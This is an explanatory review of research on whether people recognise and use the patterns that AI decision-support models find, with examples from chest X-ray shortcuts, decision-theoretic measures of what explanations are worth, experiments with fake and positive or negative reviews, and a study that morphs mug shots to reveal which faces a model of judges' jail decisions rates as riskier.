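# Whether people recognise and use the patterns that AI finds in decision support

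## What it means to recognise or use a pattern that an AI has found

In decision support, a computer system gives information or advice and a person makes the decision. Many of these systems now use machine learning. A model trained on past cases makes a prediction about a new one, and a doctor, loan officer or judge decides what to do with the prediction. The model may have learned patterns that the person never noticed, some useful and some misleading. Designers therefore often add an explanation, which here means anything meant to show the person why the model gave its output or which features matter in the case. Experiments can test whether people benefit from explanations, but the results are easy to misread without a few distinctions.

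For example, a clinician in an emergency department is reading the chest X-ray of a patient who is short of breath. A model has analysed the same X-ray and gives a high probability of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung caused by air escaping into the space around it. The clinician can accept the model's recommendation or override it, which means making a different final decision.

### Features that nobody chose

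A feature is a property of a case that can affect a prediction, such as a lab value, a phrase in a note or the shape of a face. A pattern is a regular relation between one or more features and an outcome. On a chest X-ray, the textbook feature of a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, is a thin line where the edge of the lung has come away from the chest wall, with no lung markings beyond it. The pattern is that X-rays with such a line usually come from patients with a pneumothorax.

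Someone chooses the columns for a model that works from a spreadsheet, but nobody chooses the features an image model uses. Developers feed a neural network thousands of films with labels ("pneumothorax", "no pneumothorax"), and training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the labels. The network can use any property of the pixels that improves the fit. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest films. A radiologist reviewed its errors and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to let the air out. The network's AUC, a score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect separation of sick from healthy, was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with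 a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients with a drain have already been diagnosed and treated, so the network did worse on the untreated cases, which are the ones that threaten life.

A feature like this is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the outcome in the training data but not for the right reason, so it fails elsewhere. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives other examples, including pen marks next to skin lesions and the patient's position in X-rays for Covid-19. Some shortcuts would not occur to a clinician. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2020) showed that networks can infer a patient's age and sex from a chest X-ray and exploit their correlation with the diagnosis. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), the shortcut was the hospital. Pneumonia was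 so much more common in one hospital system than in another that a simple model reached an AUC of 0.861 from those rates alone.

Newer models may still have this problem. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) found signs of shortcuts in a model trained on both images and medical text, although its performance differed little between films with and without drains (0.840 against 0.812) (*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*).

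### The main forms of explanation

Feature attribution scores each part of the input by its influence on the prediction. On an X-ray, the scores are displayed as a saliency map or heatmap, an overlay that is brightest over the areas that most raised the score for pneumothorax. For a table of lab values, a bar chart shows the influence of each value.

An explanation by similar examples shows earlier films next to the current one, with the model's output for each and often the true diagnosis. The clinician has to work out what the films have in common and whether it matters.

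A counterfactual explanation shows how the case would have to differ for the model's output to change. For example, it might show the same chest X-ray with the drain erased and the pneumothorax score now low. Some systems instead retrieve the most similar real case that got the opposite output.

Written reasons are a sentence or two about the finding and the evidence for it, much as a radiologist would write in a report. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built a system that writes such reasons for chest X-rays. Its network predicts a finding and then generates text to go with it, in wording learned from real radiology reports.

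Kayser and colleagues also distinguish three easily confused properties of an explanation. It is correct if its claims about the film are clinically true, faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. If the written reason mentions a visible lung edge but the drain produced the high score, the explanation is correct and plausible but not faithful.

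### The usual argument for explanations

The hope behind all these forms is much the same. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, who also give a formal measure of what an explanation can add, point out that anyone who offers one is assuming that people do not extract everything the features hold. Regulators rely on a related idea. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US agency that oversees medical devices, exempts some software from device regulation if, among other conditions, it lets clinicians "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. (Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, so the X-ray model would be a regulated device however well it explained itself.)

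Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The features of the case hold information that the person is not using.
2. The explanation conveys that information.
3. The person recognises the feature.
4. The person can judge whether the feature is a sound basis for the decision.
5. The person gives it the right weight.
6. So decisions improve.

Recognising a feature here means picking out something the model relies on. People can show that they recognise a feature by sorting cases correctly or by naming it. Any one of the five premises can fail while the other four hold.

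Suppose the collapse is large and the clinician saw the lung edge on the film before she looked at the model's output. The heatmap highlights the edge. She recognises it, knows what it means and weighs it properly, but her decision doesn't change because she was already using that information.

Or suppose she missed the lung edge, and the heatmap covers the whole upper right of the chest, including the lung edge, two ribs and a drain. The heatmap doesn't show which of these changed the score. If she could tell, she would know what to do. Written reasons can also fail to convey the feature, and that failure is harder to notice. A network trained on radiologists' writing will tend to describe the things radiologists describe, regardless of what produced the prediction.

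An overlay could trace the lung edge exactly, yet a clinician could mistake the line for a fold of skin, which can look much the same on an X-ray. If she is busy, she may also read only the score and not look at the overlay. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, note that the case for explanations rests on an assumption that users consider them in enough detail to catch errors.

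A clinician can misjudge a feature in two ways. She may see that the model is relying on the drain and be reassured, because drains and collapsed lungs do go together. Or she may reject a sound feature because it is strange to her. When a patient is lying on their back, free air can collect at the base of the lung and make the angle above the diaphragm look unusually deep and dark. A clinician who has only learned to look for air at the top of the chest might mistake a bright patch at the base for a fault in the model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) divides this judgement into relevance (should the feature count at all?) and mechanism (does it push the prediction the right way?). Its example of a strange but useful feature is the word "Chicago" in a model that detects fake hotel reviews. The word looks like noise, but the fakes in that dataset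 were all about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay tend to leave out details such as the street or neighbourhood, so it carries some information.

Using a pattern also means giving it the right weight. The deep, dark angle makes a pneumothorax more likely but does not prove it. The clinician could accept the sign as real and still err, either by treating it as proof or by leaving her estimate unchanged. The FDA guidance warns of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system, and says it is likely to be worse when there is little time. That bias would push her towards treating the sign as proof.

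Even if all five premises hold, the conclusion also requires that a better estimate would change what she does. It would not if the patient is stable and she would keep a small pneumothorax under observation whether she put its probability at 60 or at 80 per cent.

Fok (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, doubts that understanding the model's reasoning is the right aim, and argues that an explanation helps with a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. For example, if a system highlights a path out of a maze, anyone can trace the path to check that it reaches the exit, without knowing how the system found it. A heatmap on an X-ray helps less. It shows the clinician where to look again, but she may be just as unsure about a faint line after a second look.

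### What the model relies on and what matters

Chen and colleagues distinguish the rule a model uses to turn inputs into outputs from the true relation between inputs and outcomes. Standard explanations are computed from the model, so they give information about the model's rule. Chen and colleagues use the example of an alien who reads no human language and is sorting news articles by topic. Highlighting the word "basketball" can teach the alien that the model files such articles under sport, but it can't help the alien tell whether the model is right, because the alien doesn't know what the word means. The clinician can judge the model better than the alien only to the extent that she knows something about lungs, drains and hospitals that she can compare with the highlighted feature.

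Whether a pattern matters also depends on the task. In the collection that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues studied, 80 per cent of the pneumothoraces in the test set had a drain, so the drain did predict the label there. It might be quite a good feature for finding old, treated cases in an archive, but it is a bad one in the emergency department, where the aim is to find patients nobody has treated yet.

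### Agreeing with advice and using a pattern

To use a feature or pattern is to let it change one's decision in the direction the evidence supports. Agreement with the model is poor evidence of that. If the clinician would have diagnosed a pneumothorax unaided, her agreement says nothing about what she took from the advice. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build this into their definition. They define a person's reliance on an AI as

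Pr(final decision = AI's recommendation | AI's recommendation ≠ person's own judgement)

Reliance is how often the person goes with the AI when the two differ. It is undefined where they already agree.

A reliance figure does not measure whether the person followed the advice in the right cases. Suppose a clinician and a model disagree about a yes-or-no diagnosis on 20 films, and the model is right on 12 and the clinician on 8. She follows the model on 12 films, so her reliance is 60 per cent. If those are the 12 on which the model was right, all 20 of her final diagnoses are correct. If they are the 8 on which it was wrong and 4 of the others, only 4 are correct. Following the model when it is wrong is called overreliance, and a clinician with 60 per cent reliance here could do it on none of those 8 films or on all of them.

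A well-chosen switch doesn't prove that she used the pattern in the explanation either. She might have followed the model because its advice sounded confident, or overridden it because she distrusts it on blurred films. Finding the explanation's effect requires comparing her with someone who got the same advice without the explanation.

### What each kind of study can show

Eldridge, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *Defining Feasibility and Pilot Studies in Preparation for Randomised Controlled Trials*, define a pilot study as one that runs all or part of a future study on a smaller scale to find out whether something can be done, whether to go ahead and how. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tried out their design on five people to learn how many decisions a participant could make in 30 minutes, whether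 seeing the same cases twice felt unnatural and whether the instructions were clear. The answers are not evidence of whether explanations work. Researchers also call small trials that estimate an effect "pilots", but with so few people the estimate can easily be far off.

A randomised experiment can show whether an explanation changes decisions. Because people are randomly assigned to what they see, a difference in decision quality larger than chance would produce comes from what they saw. An explanation's behavioural value is the difference in decision quality between people who were given it and people who weren't. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used one group with no AI, one with recommendations only and one with recommendations and explanations. Without the recommendations-only group, the effect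 of the recommendations would be attributed to the explanations.

If heatmaps make no difference in such an experiment, it is hard to tell whether the clinicians ignored them, misread them or already knew what they showed. Some designs narrow this down by recording a first decision before the advice appears, which shows who changed their mind. But people who have just committed to a decision may be less willing to follow the model than they would be on a normal shift.

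Think-aloud studies reveal more of the reasoning because participants say what they are thinking while they work. In *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice*, Yoon, Boutis and colleagues (2020) had seven medical students and four physicians with radiology training do this as they read X-rays of children's elbows. If a participant was silent for about ten seconds, the experimenter told them to keep talking. A study like this could record the clinician calling the lung edge a skin fold, which no accuracy score would reveal.

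Thinking aloud will miss other things, because people can report only the thoughts they attend to, as *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It* notes of physicians making diagnoses. An expert who sees the collapse at a glance may be unable to say much about how they saw it. Talking might also change how people think. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which plain thinking aloud did not change performance, but asking people to explain their thoughts improved it. Buçinca and colleagues nonetheless suspect that people who think aloud over an AI's advice put in more effort than usual. If so, these studies will overstate how carefully people read the AI's explanations.

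Many studies only ask people whether they understood the explanation, trusted it or found it useful. The clinician could sincerely answer yes to all three after mistaking a skin fold for a lung edge, or after being reassured by the drain. People also tend to overestimate how well they understand how things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Spillner and colleagues cite this effect as a reason for caution about self-reported satisfaction. Kayser and colleagues ask participants how useful each explanation was and measure their accuracy separately, so the two can be compared.

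A harder test is to have people predict the model's output, since their predictions can be marked right or wrong. Someone who can predict that the model will report a pneumothorax whenever a drain is visible has recognised the feature. But the task makes people study the explanation, which a clinician with a patient waiting doesn't have to do. It also doesn't test the clinician's own diagnosis, so she could predict the model's output perfectly and still discharge a patient who needs treatment.

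## How much an explanation could improve a decision

If heatmaps make no difference in an experiment, the heatmaps may have been poor, or the decisions may have had little room to improve. To tell these apart, researchers need to estimate how good the decisions could have been. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo and colleagues do this by comparing people with an ideal reasoner who makes the best possible use of the same information.

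### Scoring the best possible decision

Four things define the decision problem. The state is the relevant fact that nobody knows yet, such as whether a patient has a disease. The action is what the person chooses. The utility is a score for each combination of action and state. The signal is whatever the person sees before choosing, which can include the features of the case, the model's prediction and an explanation.

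In one of the paper's examples, a doctor decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering it scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and not ordering it scores 0.5 either way. The biopsy is therefore the better choice whenever the disease is more likely than not, so a signal has value only if it can move the probability across 50 per cent.

The ideal reasoner knows how often each signal goes with each state. Given a signal, the reasoner works out the probability of disease by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and takes the action with the highest expected score. The average result over all cases is

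R_V = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

where V is the kind of signal, v is its value in a particular case, a is the action, s is the state, u is the utility and E is an average. Nobody who sees only V can beat R_V on average, whatever method they use. Guo and colleagues calculate it for three signals:

- R_∅ is the score from the prior alone. The reasoner knows how common the disease is but nothing about the patient, so the best policy is to do the same thing every time.
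- R_X is the score from all the features of the case.
- R_AH is the score of a reasoner who sees only the decisions that people made without the explanation.

R_AH measures how much information people's decisions contain, rather than how often they are correct. Someone who is wrong on 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases has still given very informative answers, because an ideal reasoner could reverse every one and score 90. People make these decisions without the explanation, but in the paper's definition they have already seen the model's prediction.

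Three differences then measure the value of an explanation. Its theoretical value is R_X − R_∅, the most anyone could gain from the features. Its complementary value is R_X − R_AH, the part of that gain that people's decisions don't yet capture. Its behavioural value is the difference between people's actual scores with and without the explanation.

In a hypothetical set of 100 chest X-rays, half come from patients with a pneumothorax, and each correct diagnosis scores one point. Giving the same answer every time would score 50, and ideal use of the features would score 80. Clinicians who see the film and the model's prediction score 60, and other clinicians who also see a heatmap score 65. Assuming that nobody could improve on the 60 by reversing answers, R_AH is also 60. The theoretical value is then 30 points (80 − 50), the complementary value is 20 (80 − 60) and the behavioural value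 is 5 (65 − 60). The heatmap therefore added 5 of the 20 points available. If the clinicians had already scored 74 without it, the same 5 points would have been most of the 6 remaining.

The theoretical value is the same for every explanation because it depends only on the task. Guo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the first thing to check is whether the task is worth explaining. If ideal use of the features gave 53 correct answers instead of 80, no heatmap could much improve the decisions of clinicians who knew the base rate. The behavioural value can exceed the theoretical value only if people without the explanation do worse than they would by giving the same answer every time. In that case, telling them the base rate would be a simpler remedy.

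Guo and colleagues also estimated the first two values from hospital records, with heart dysfunction as the disease. They derived the decisions by applying a fixed rule to radiologists' reports, rather than using decisions that doctors had made. Ideal use of the features raised the score by about 0.12 from a baseline of roughly 0.5. The complementary value was also about 0.12, which suggests that the derived decisions captured very little of the available information, though this may reflect the rule more than the radiologists.

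### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from an explanation

The paper's first proposition is that adding an explanation to the features and the prediction leaves the ideal score unchanged:

R_(features + prediction + explanation) = R_(features + prediction)

This holds because a program computes the explanation from the features and the prediction, so anyone with both and unlimited ability to calculate could produce it without help. The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce a second signal from a first without looking at the unknown state the decision depends on, the second can't be worth more than the first in any decision. For example, a summary adds nothing for someone who remembers the whole report. By the same argument, the prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who sees all the model's inputs.

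Offering an explanation therefore assumes that people fail to use all the information available to them. Guo and colleagues call this assuming irrationality, which is a strong word because their ideal reasoner already knows how every feature relates to the outcome. A clinician could reason flawlessly and still fall short of that ideal because she never learned that a deep, dark angle at the base of the lung can mean free air. She could also be short of time, or have missed a faint line on a poor screen.

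The paper describes two ways an explanation can help such people. Some perceive the case imprecisely, and may find it easier to work out how the explanation relates to the outcome than how the raw features do. Others perceive the case accurately but choose badly, and an explanation may help them judge whether the prediction is right. Both groups need some prior knowledge. Someone who does not know how the features or the predictions relate to the outcome cannot judge either, and could gain only from an explanation that stated the probability outright.

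Guo and colleagues disagree with Fok's argument that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person check the answer. They point out that an explanation could help without revealing anything about the answer. For example, a note that the model is unreliable could lead a clinician to rely more on her own knowledge, even though it contains no information about whether the patient's lung has collapsed.

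### When people know something the model doesn't

The clinician may have seen the patient struggle for breath, which the image model's features don't include. In that case R_X, which is calculated from those features, is too low to serve as a ceiling. Guo and colleagues correct for this by using people's decisions as a stand-in for their private information. They calculate the ideal score from the model's features alone, and then from the features and the decisions together. If the second score is higher, the decisions contain information that the features lack, and the second score becomes the ceiling. In the X-ray example, a rise from 80 to 86 would increase the possible improvement from 20 points to 26. The correction can detect only information that affects people's decisions, so it would miss the breathlessness if the clinician noticed it but ignored it.

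People and models seem to hold different information. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, compared five image models with radiologists' written reports on the same chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart problems as the ground truth. The models' predictions and the reports each contained information that the other lacked.

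People do not always use the information available to them. The same researchers reanalysed the decisions of 5,524 people about whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. On a scale where 0 is the base rate alone and 100 is ideal use of all the available information, people's own decisions reached about 15 and the model's predictions about 65. When people could see the predictions, their decisions reached only about 30, less than half the model's score. A flickering face was one cue that people could have used more.

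For the same reason, a more accurate model isn't necessarily a better adviser. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) distinguishes the value of a model's output by itself, which is what benchmarks measure, from its value in combination with what the person already knows. Guo, Wu and colleagues tested this on 421 people estimating house prices. They gave two of the six features meaningless names and rescaled the values, so that participants could make little of them. One model used only the four features that people understood. The other used all six, but with noise added to keep its accuracy down, so the two models were about equally accurate. Participants' average error fell by 6.24 percentage points with the six-feature model and by 5.96 with the four-feature model.

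That difference is small, especially since the researchers had arranged for the first model to have information that people didn't. The difference was larger (6.94 against 5.31) when the explanation also marked the features containing information that earlier participants hadn't used. *ComplLLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to text by training a language model to find information that people haven't used. The paper also notes that human-AI teams do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

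### Fake hotel reviews and the random heatmap

Guo and colleagues applied their measures to two earlier experiments with different results. In the first, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants read hotel reviews and said whether each was genuine or fake. Half the reviews came from TripAdvisor and half from people paid to invent a stay. A simple model that weighted individual words classified 87 per cent of them correctly. Each group had 80 participants, and each participant judged 20 reviews.

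Some participants saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights. Others saw two examples from the training data, the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake one. Another group saw a random heatmap, which shaded ten words chosen by chance.

In the reanalysis, the heatmap added 0.10 to accuracy (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.13), the examples added 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) and the random heatmap added 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10). The original experiment had two groups that could serve as the comparison, and these figures depend on which one is used.

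| What participants saw | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Review only | 51.1 |
| Review and the model's prediction | 61.9 |
| The same, with a random heatmap | about 69 |
| The same, with examples | 69.7 |
| The same, with a heatmap | 72.5 |
| Prediction and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6 |
| Model alone | 87.0 |

The reported gains match the second row. If the comparison had been with people who saw only the review, the heatmap would have seemed to add 21 points, but about half of that gain came from the prediction.

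Explanations had plenty of room to improve people's decisions. Without an explanation, those decisions were worth about 0.1 more than the base rate, which Guo and colleagues put at about a fifth of the theoretical value. That implies an ideal score close to 100 per cent, well above the model's 87. The ideal score is an estimate, though, and for text it can come out too high, because no two reviews are the same and an ideal reasoner could "learn" the right answer to each one. To reduce this risk, the researchers group similar reviews and check that the score holds up on reviews they had set aside. But even if the best achievable score were no higher than the model's accuracy, participants with only the prediction were 25 points below it, and they could have closed the gap by agreeing with the model every time.

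An ideal reasoner would learn nothing new about a review from randomly shaded words, which also don't show what the model relied on. The random heatmap still produced about two thirds of the gain that the real heatmap did.

The likely reason is that any heatmap made people follow the model more. Participants agreed with 78.7 per cent of its predictions when they had the real heatmap and 73.4 per cent when they had the random one. Someone who agreed with 78.7 per cent of the predictions without knowing which were right would have an accuracy of about 71 per cent (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13), and participants with the real heatmap scored 72.5. The same calculation for the random heatmap gives 67 per cent, and participants scored about 69. So most of the improvement seems to have come from people deferring more to a model that was far better than they were at the task. If the model had been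 wrong more often than right, the same deference would have lowered their accuracy.

Lai and Tan interpret the comparison more favourably. They conclude that the word weights had more than a placebo effect, because people agreed with the model significantly more often with the real heatmap than with the random one. That may be right, but more agreement doesn't mean more accuracy, and highlights that look sensible may be more convincing without being more informative. If people were learning from the heatmap when to trust the model, they should have agreed with its correct predictions more than with its mistakes. They did, slightly, but the difference was statistically significant only with the random heatmap.

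Other results from the experiment suggest that people were responding to reassurance. One sentence giving the model's accuracy helped participants at least as much as the heatmap did. When Lai and Tan falsely told participants that the model was 50 per cent accurate, no better than a coin toss, they still did significantly better than participants who got no figure.

Behavioural value, as Guo and colleagues define it, is the whole effect of giving people the explanation, including any effect of merely having one. To measure what the content contributes, researchers need a comparison group that receives an empty explanation, as Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*. In their chess study, which is small and still in progress, the empty explanation is that a recommended move "is the most advantageous", while the useful one identifies the two pieces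 the move attacks. By that standard, the content of Lai and Tan's heatmap added around 3 points rather than 10, and even the 3 is uncertain because the two intervals overlap. The comparison is also imperfect because random shading might make people read more slowly and carefully, which would be a real benefit of a sort.

### Positive and negative reviews

In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), people judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative. The researchers chose 50 clear-cut beer reviews and 50 clear-cut book reviews on which the model was right 84 per cent of the time, close to people's accuracy alone in pilot studies. Some explanations highlighted words supporting the model's answer, some highlighted words for both answers, and an adaptive version highlighted words for both only when the model was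 unsure. In another version, one of the researchers picked the phrases by hand.

The comparison group saw the model's answer and its confidence, so the experiment tested what explanations add to these. The explanations added almost nothing. On the beer reviews, people scored 82 per cent alone, 89 per cent with the answer and confidence, and 88 per cent when the words supporting the answer were also highlighted. Across both sets of reviews and all four kinds of explanation, the effects in the reanalysis ranged from −0.02 to 0.01. The hand-picked phrases had an effect of 0.00 on both sets.

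Guo and colleagues attribute the null result to how little useful information the explanations added. An ideal reasoner who already knew people's decisions would have gained almost nothing from also seeing the explanations. They say that anyone who had calculated this beforehand would have predicted the null result. By the same calculation, the heatmaps and examples in the fake-review task provided between 26 and 39 per cent of the complementary value.

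This claim may be too strong. People still got 11 in 100 beer reviews wrong, so their accuracy could have improved, even if the highlighted words alone couldn't improve it. An explanation can also help by prompting people to look at the features again, which the calculation leaves out. The random heatmap raised accuracy even though it had no relevant content, which is hard to reconcile with any forecast based on content.

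Bansal and colleagues found a different reason in their own data. On the beer reviews, highlighting the words that supported the model's answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The model was right on 42 of the 50 reviews and wrong on 8, so a gain of 2 percentage points on the 42 would cancel a loss of about 10 on the 8. The average change in accuracy would then be about zero, even though the explanation had changed many decisions.

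More deference to the model would explain the results of both experiments. It would have raised accuracy on the fake reviews, where the model was much more accurate than people. It could not have done so on the beer reviews, because people who combined the model's answer with their own judgement were already more accurate than the model. A gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that anyone learned something from the highlighted words, particularly when the model is more accurate than people. The information-based account could still be true as well.

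### An audit without people

In their last demonstration, on auditing a language model, Guo and colleagues trained one model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to tell which model had written a sample of text. The explanation described up to five patterns in the model's internal activity, which the researchers had extracted with a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates such activity into simpler parts. One or two descriptions made no difference to accuracy, but three raised it by 0.02, four by 0.03 and five by 0.04.

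For an ideal reasoner, the value stopped growing after three descriptions, and the judgements fell well short of the ideal score throughout. However, a language model, Qwen3-14B, stood in for human participants, and it had also written the descriptions. The experiment is a useful guide to calculating the measures for an audit, but it didn't test whether human auditors would use the patterns. Unlike in the other cases, the unknown in an audit is the model itself. The model's internal activity could reveal something that the text doesn't, so here even an ideal reasoner might gain from an explanation.

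### What a null result can show

A well-run experiment may find no difference between people with and without heatmaps. If the theoretical value was small, the result is not evidence for or against heatmaps, because no explanation could have helped much on that task. If the theoretical value was large and the complementary value small, people were already using the features. They may have recognised everything the heatmap highlighted.

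A null result is more informative when the complementary value was large, because there was something to gain and people didn't gain it. It still doesn't show where they went wrong. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, list four places where a decision can lose quality: people may start with the wrong base rate, misread the signal, revise their beliefs by the wrong amount, or choose an action that doesn't fit their beliefs. Separating these takes extra measurements, such as asking for a probability as well as a decision.

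A large gap between people's scores and the ideal score also does not prove that people reasoned badly. Hullman and colleagues argue that an experiment can show this only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision. They found that only 10 of 39 studies reporting flaws in people's decisions with AI advice met this standard in at least one condition. In their example, participants decide whether to book flights and see how confident a model is, but never learn how often flights are late. Lai and Tan's participants had three practice reviews, too few to learn what fake reviews have in common, so much of the gap in that experiment could be due to lack of knowledge.

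"No significant difference" can mean that the effect was close to zero or that the study was too small to detect it. In the X-ray example, an interval from −2 to 4 points would show that the heatmap achieved at most about a fifth of the possible 20-point improvement. An interval from −12 to 22 would also be a null result, but the heatmap could have achieved the full improvement. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) point out in *OpenHEXAI* that the number of participants needed depends on how noisy or complex the dataset is, and on which explanations and measures the researchers compare.

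Researchers can estimate much of this before the main experiment. Guo and colleagues recommend a pilot in which people do the task without explanations. Researchers can use the pilot decisions to estimate R_AH, then calculate how much each candidate explanation would add for an ideal reasoner who already had those decisions. They can compare a dozen explanations this way without recruiting anyone else, but the calculation won't predict every effect on behaviour, as the random heatmap shows. If participants in the main experiment will see the model's prediction, pilot participants should see it too, or the pilot will overstate how much explanations could improve decisions.

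Bansal and colleagues ran pilots without any AI and used them to choose reviews on which the model was about as accurate as people. But people and the model can be equally accurate while making different mistakes. They tended to get the same book reviews wrong, so the model's advice helped less there than it did with the beer reviews. The researchers could have found this overlap before the main experiment by comparing the pilot decisions with the model's answers review by review.

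## Whether people can see and name the features a model relies on

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) tested whether people can pick out the features a model relies on, using a model of how judges decide whom to jail before trial. Experiments that measure only final decisions do not test this.

The records came from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Within a day or two of an arrest, a judge there decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be rearrested. Judges jailed about 23 per cent of defendants.

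### Guessing whom the judge jailed

The researchers trained a neural network to predict the judge's decision using only the pixels of the defendant's mug shot. On new cases its AUC was 0.625. Adding the charge, criminal record, age and sex raised the AUC to 0.780, so the face accounted for between a quarter and a half of what was predictable, depending on the measure. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest mug-shot scores 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest. Jailing rates for people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes differed by only 4.8 points.

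The network gave men much higher scores than women, and slightly lower scores to people whom raters found attractive, competent or trustworthy. These and other known features explained only about 22 per cent of the variation in its scores.

To test whether people could see the rest, the researchers showed paid participants 50 pairs of real mug shots, with the defendants in each pair matched by sex, race and five-year age band. Participants chose the defendant they thought the judge was more likely to jail, earning five cents for each correct answer and getting feedback after every pair. After the first ten pairs, which were treated as practice, they were right 51.4 per cent of the time, a statistically significant but very small improvement on chance.

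The researchers also found that people's guesses explained 0.25% of the variation in judges' decisions (an R² of 0.0025), while the network explained 3.31%, 13 times as much. Both shares are small because judges' decisions depend on much that a photograph doesn't show.

That ratio probably exaggerates the gap, because the matching stopped participants from using sex, race or age, while the network's R² includes whatever the network gained from them. In a later, much smaller sample of pairs matched on sex and race, the network's R² was about half as large, at 0.0166, but people still did far worse.

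### Why a heatmap doesn't name the feature

A saliency map, which is a heatmap laid over the mug shot, might show people which features a model relies on. Ludwig and Mullainathan first tried this with age, which everyone can recognise. They trained a network to estimate age from the mug shots and drew a saliency map for a representative face. The map highlighted almost everything, because age shows in nearly every part of a face.

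A common kind of saliency map uses the gradient of the model's prediction m(x) for an image x. For each pixel, the gradient ∇m(x) measures how much the prediction would change if that pixel changed slightly. The map colours the pixels with the largest effects. This shows where a change would matter, but a viewer also needs to know what about that area affects the prediction, and in which direction.

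The paper's example is a map that highlights a cat's whiskers. The map doesn't show whether the animal would look more like a dog if the whiskers were longer, shorter or less even. Similarly, a bright patch over a defendant's jaw could reflect its width, stubble or the expression around the mouth. Someone who can't tell which of these matters won't know what to look for in the next face.

The problem is less serious when the feature is small and viewers already know its name and direction from their training, as radiologists do for the edge of a collapsed lung.

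### Morphing one face into another

The gradient also shows how to change each pixel to raise the prediction fastest. The researchers used this to produce pairs of faces that differ mainly in the features the network relies on, a method they call morphing.

Changing the pixels directly by following the gradient soon produces an image that has a new score but no longer looks like a person, because most combinations of pixels are not faces. To avoid this, the researchers first built a generative model of mug shots from two networks that train against each other. A generator turns a list of numbers, z, into an image G(z), and a second network is trained to distinguish those images from real mug shots. Each network has to improve as the other does, until the generator produces realistic mug shots and similar lists of numbers give similar faces.

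The morphing then goes as follows:

1. Choose a random z and generate the face G(z).
2. Calculate how the predicted chance of jail, m(G(z)), changes with each number in z.
3. Move z slightly in the direction that raises the prediction.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times, or go the other way to lower the prediction.

In one example, the predicted chance of jail was 13 per cent at one end of the morph and 41 per cent at the other. Two real mug shots differ in many ways unrelated to the prediction, and a viewer can easily focus on one of those. The morphs, which are counterfactual explanations, leave out most of these differences. A participant who sees many morphs can look for what the changes have in common.

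The researchers checked the morphing method on age before using it on jail decisions. They told participants only that the two images in each pair differed in some hidden way. With feedback, participants picked the older face 97.8 per cent of the time, and 81.5 per cent of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour. So morphing can convey a feature that people already know how to see, provided the generator can draw it, but people can't name a feature they have no concept of.

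### "Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced"

Next, 54 participants each saw 50 pairs of faces morphed to raise or lower the predicted risk of jail. They again received payment and feedback. At first they did little better than chance, as people had with real mug shots. Their accuracy rose by more than 10 percentage points after 20 pairs and reached 67 per cent after 30.

Participants then described the differences in their own words. Common descriptions were "shaved", "cleaner" and "scruffy". Three research assistants who did not know the study's findings sorted the comments into categories, and nearly 40 per cent of participants had mentioned how well-groomed the person looked. Better-groomed faces had a lower predicted chance of jail. Participants who had seen mostly different pairs mentioned grooming almost as often as participants in general, so the agreement didn't come from a few striking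 images.

Ludwig and Mullainathan deliberately left the naming to outsiders, because a researcher who looks at morphed faces may see whatever they expect. Independent agreement makes that less likely, but the 54 outsiders could still share a stereotype about what criminals look like.

They therefore asked 343 other people to rate how well-groomed the defendants looked in about 33,000 real mug shots, on a nine-point scale. A face rated one standard deviation better groomed had a predicted chance of jail 1.74 percentage points lower. This is good evidence that the first group had named something the network's scores track, because the ratings should have been unrelated to those scores if the group had imagined the feature.

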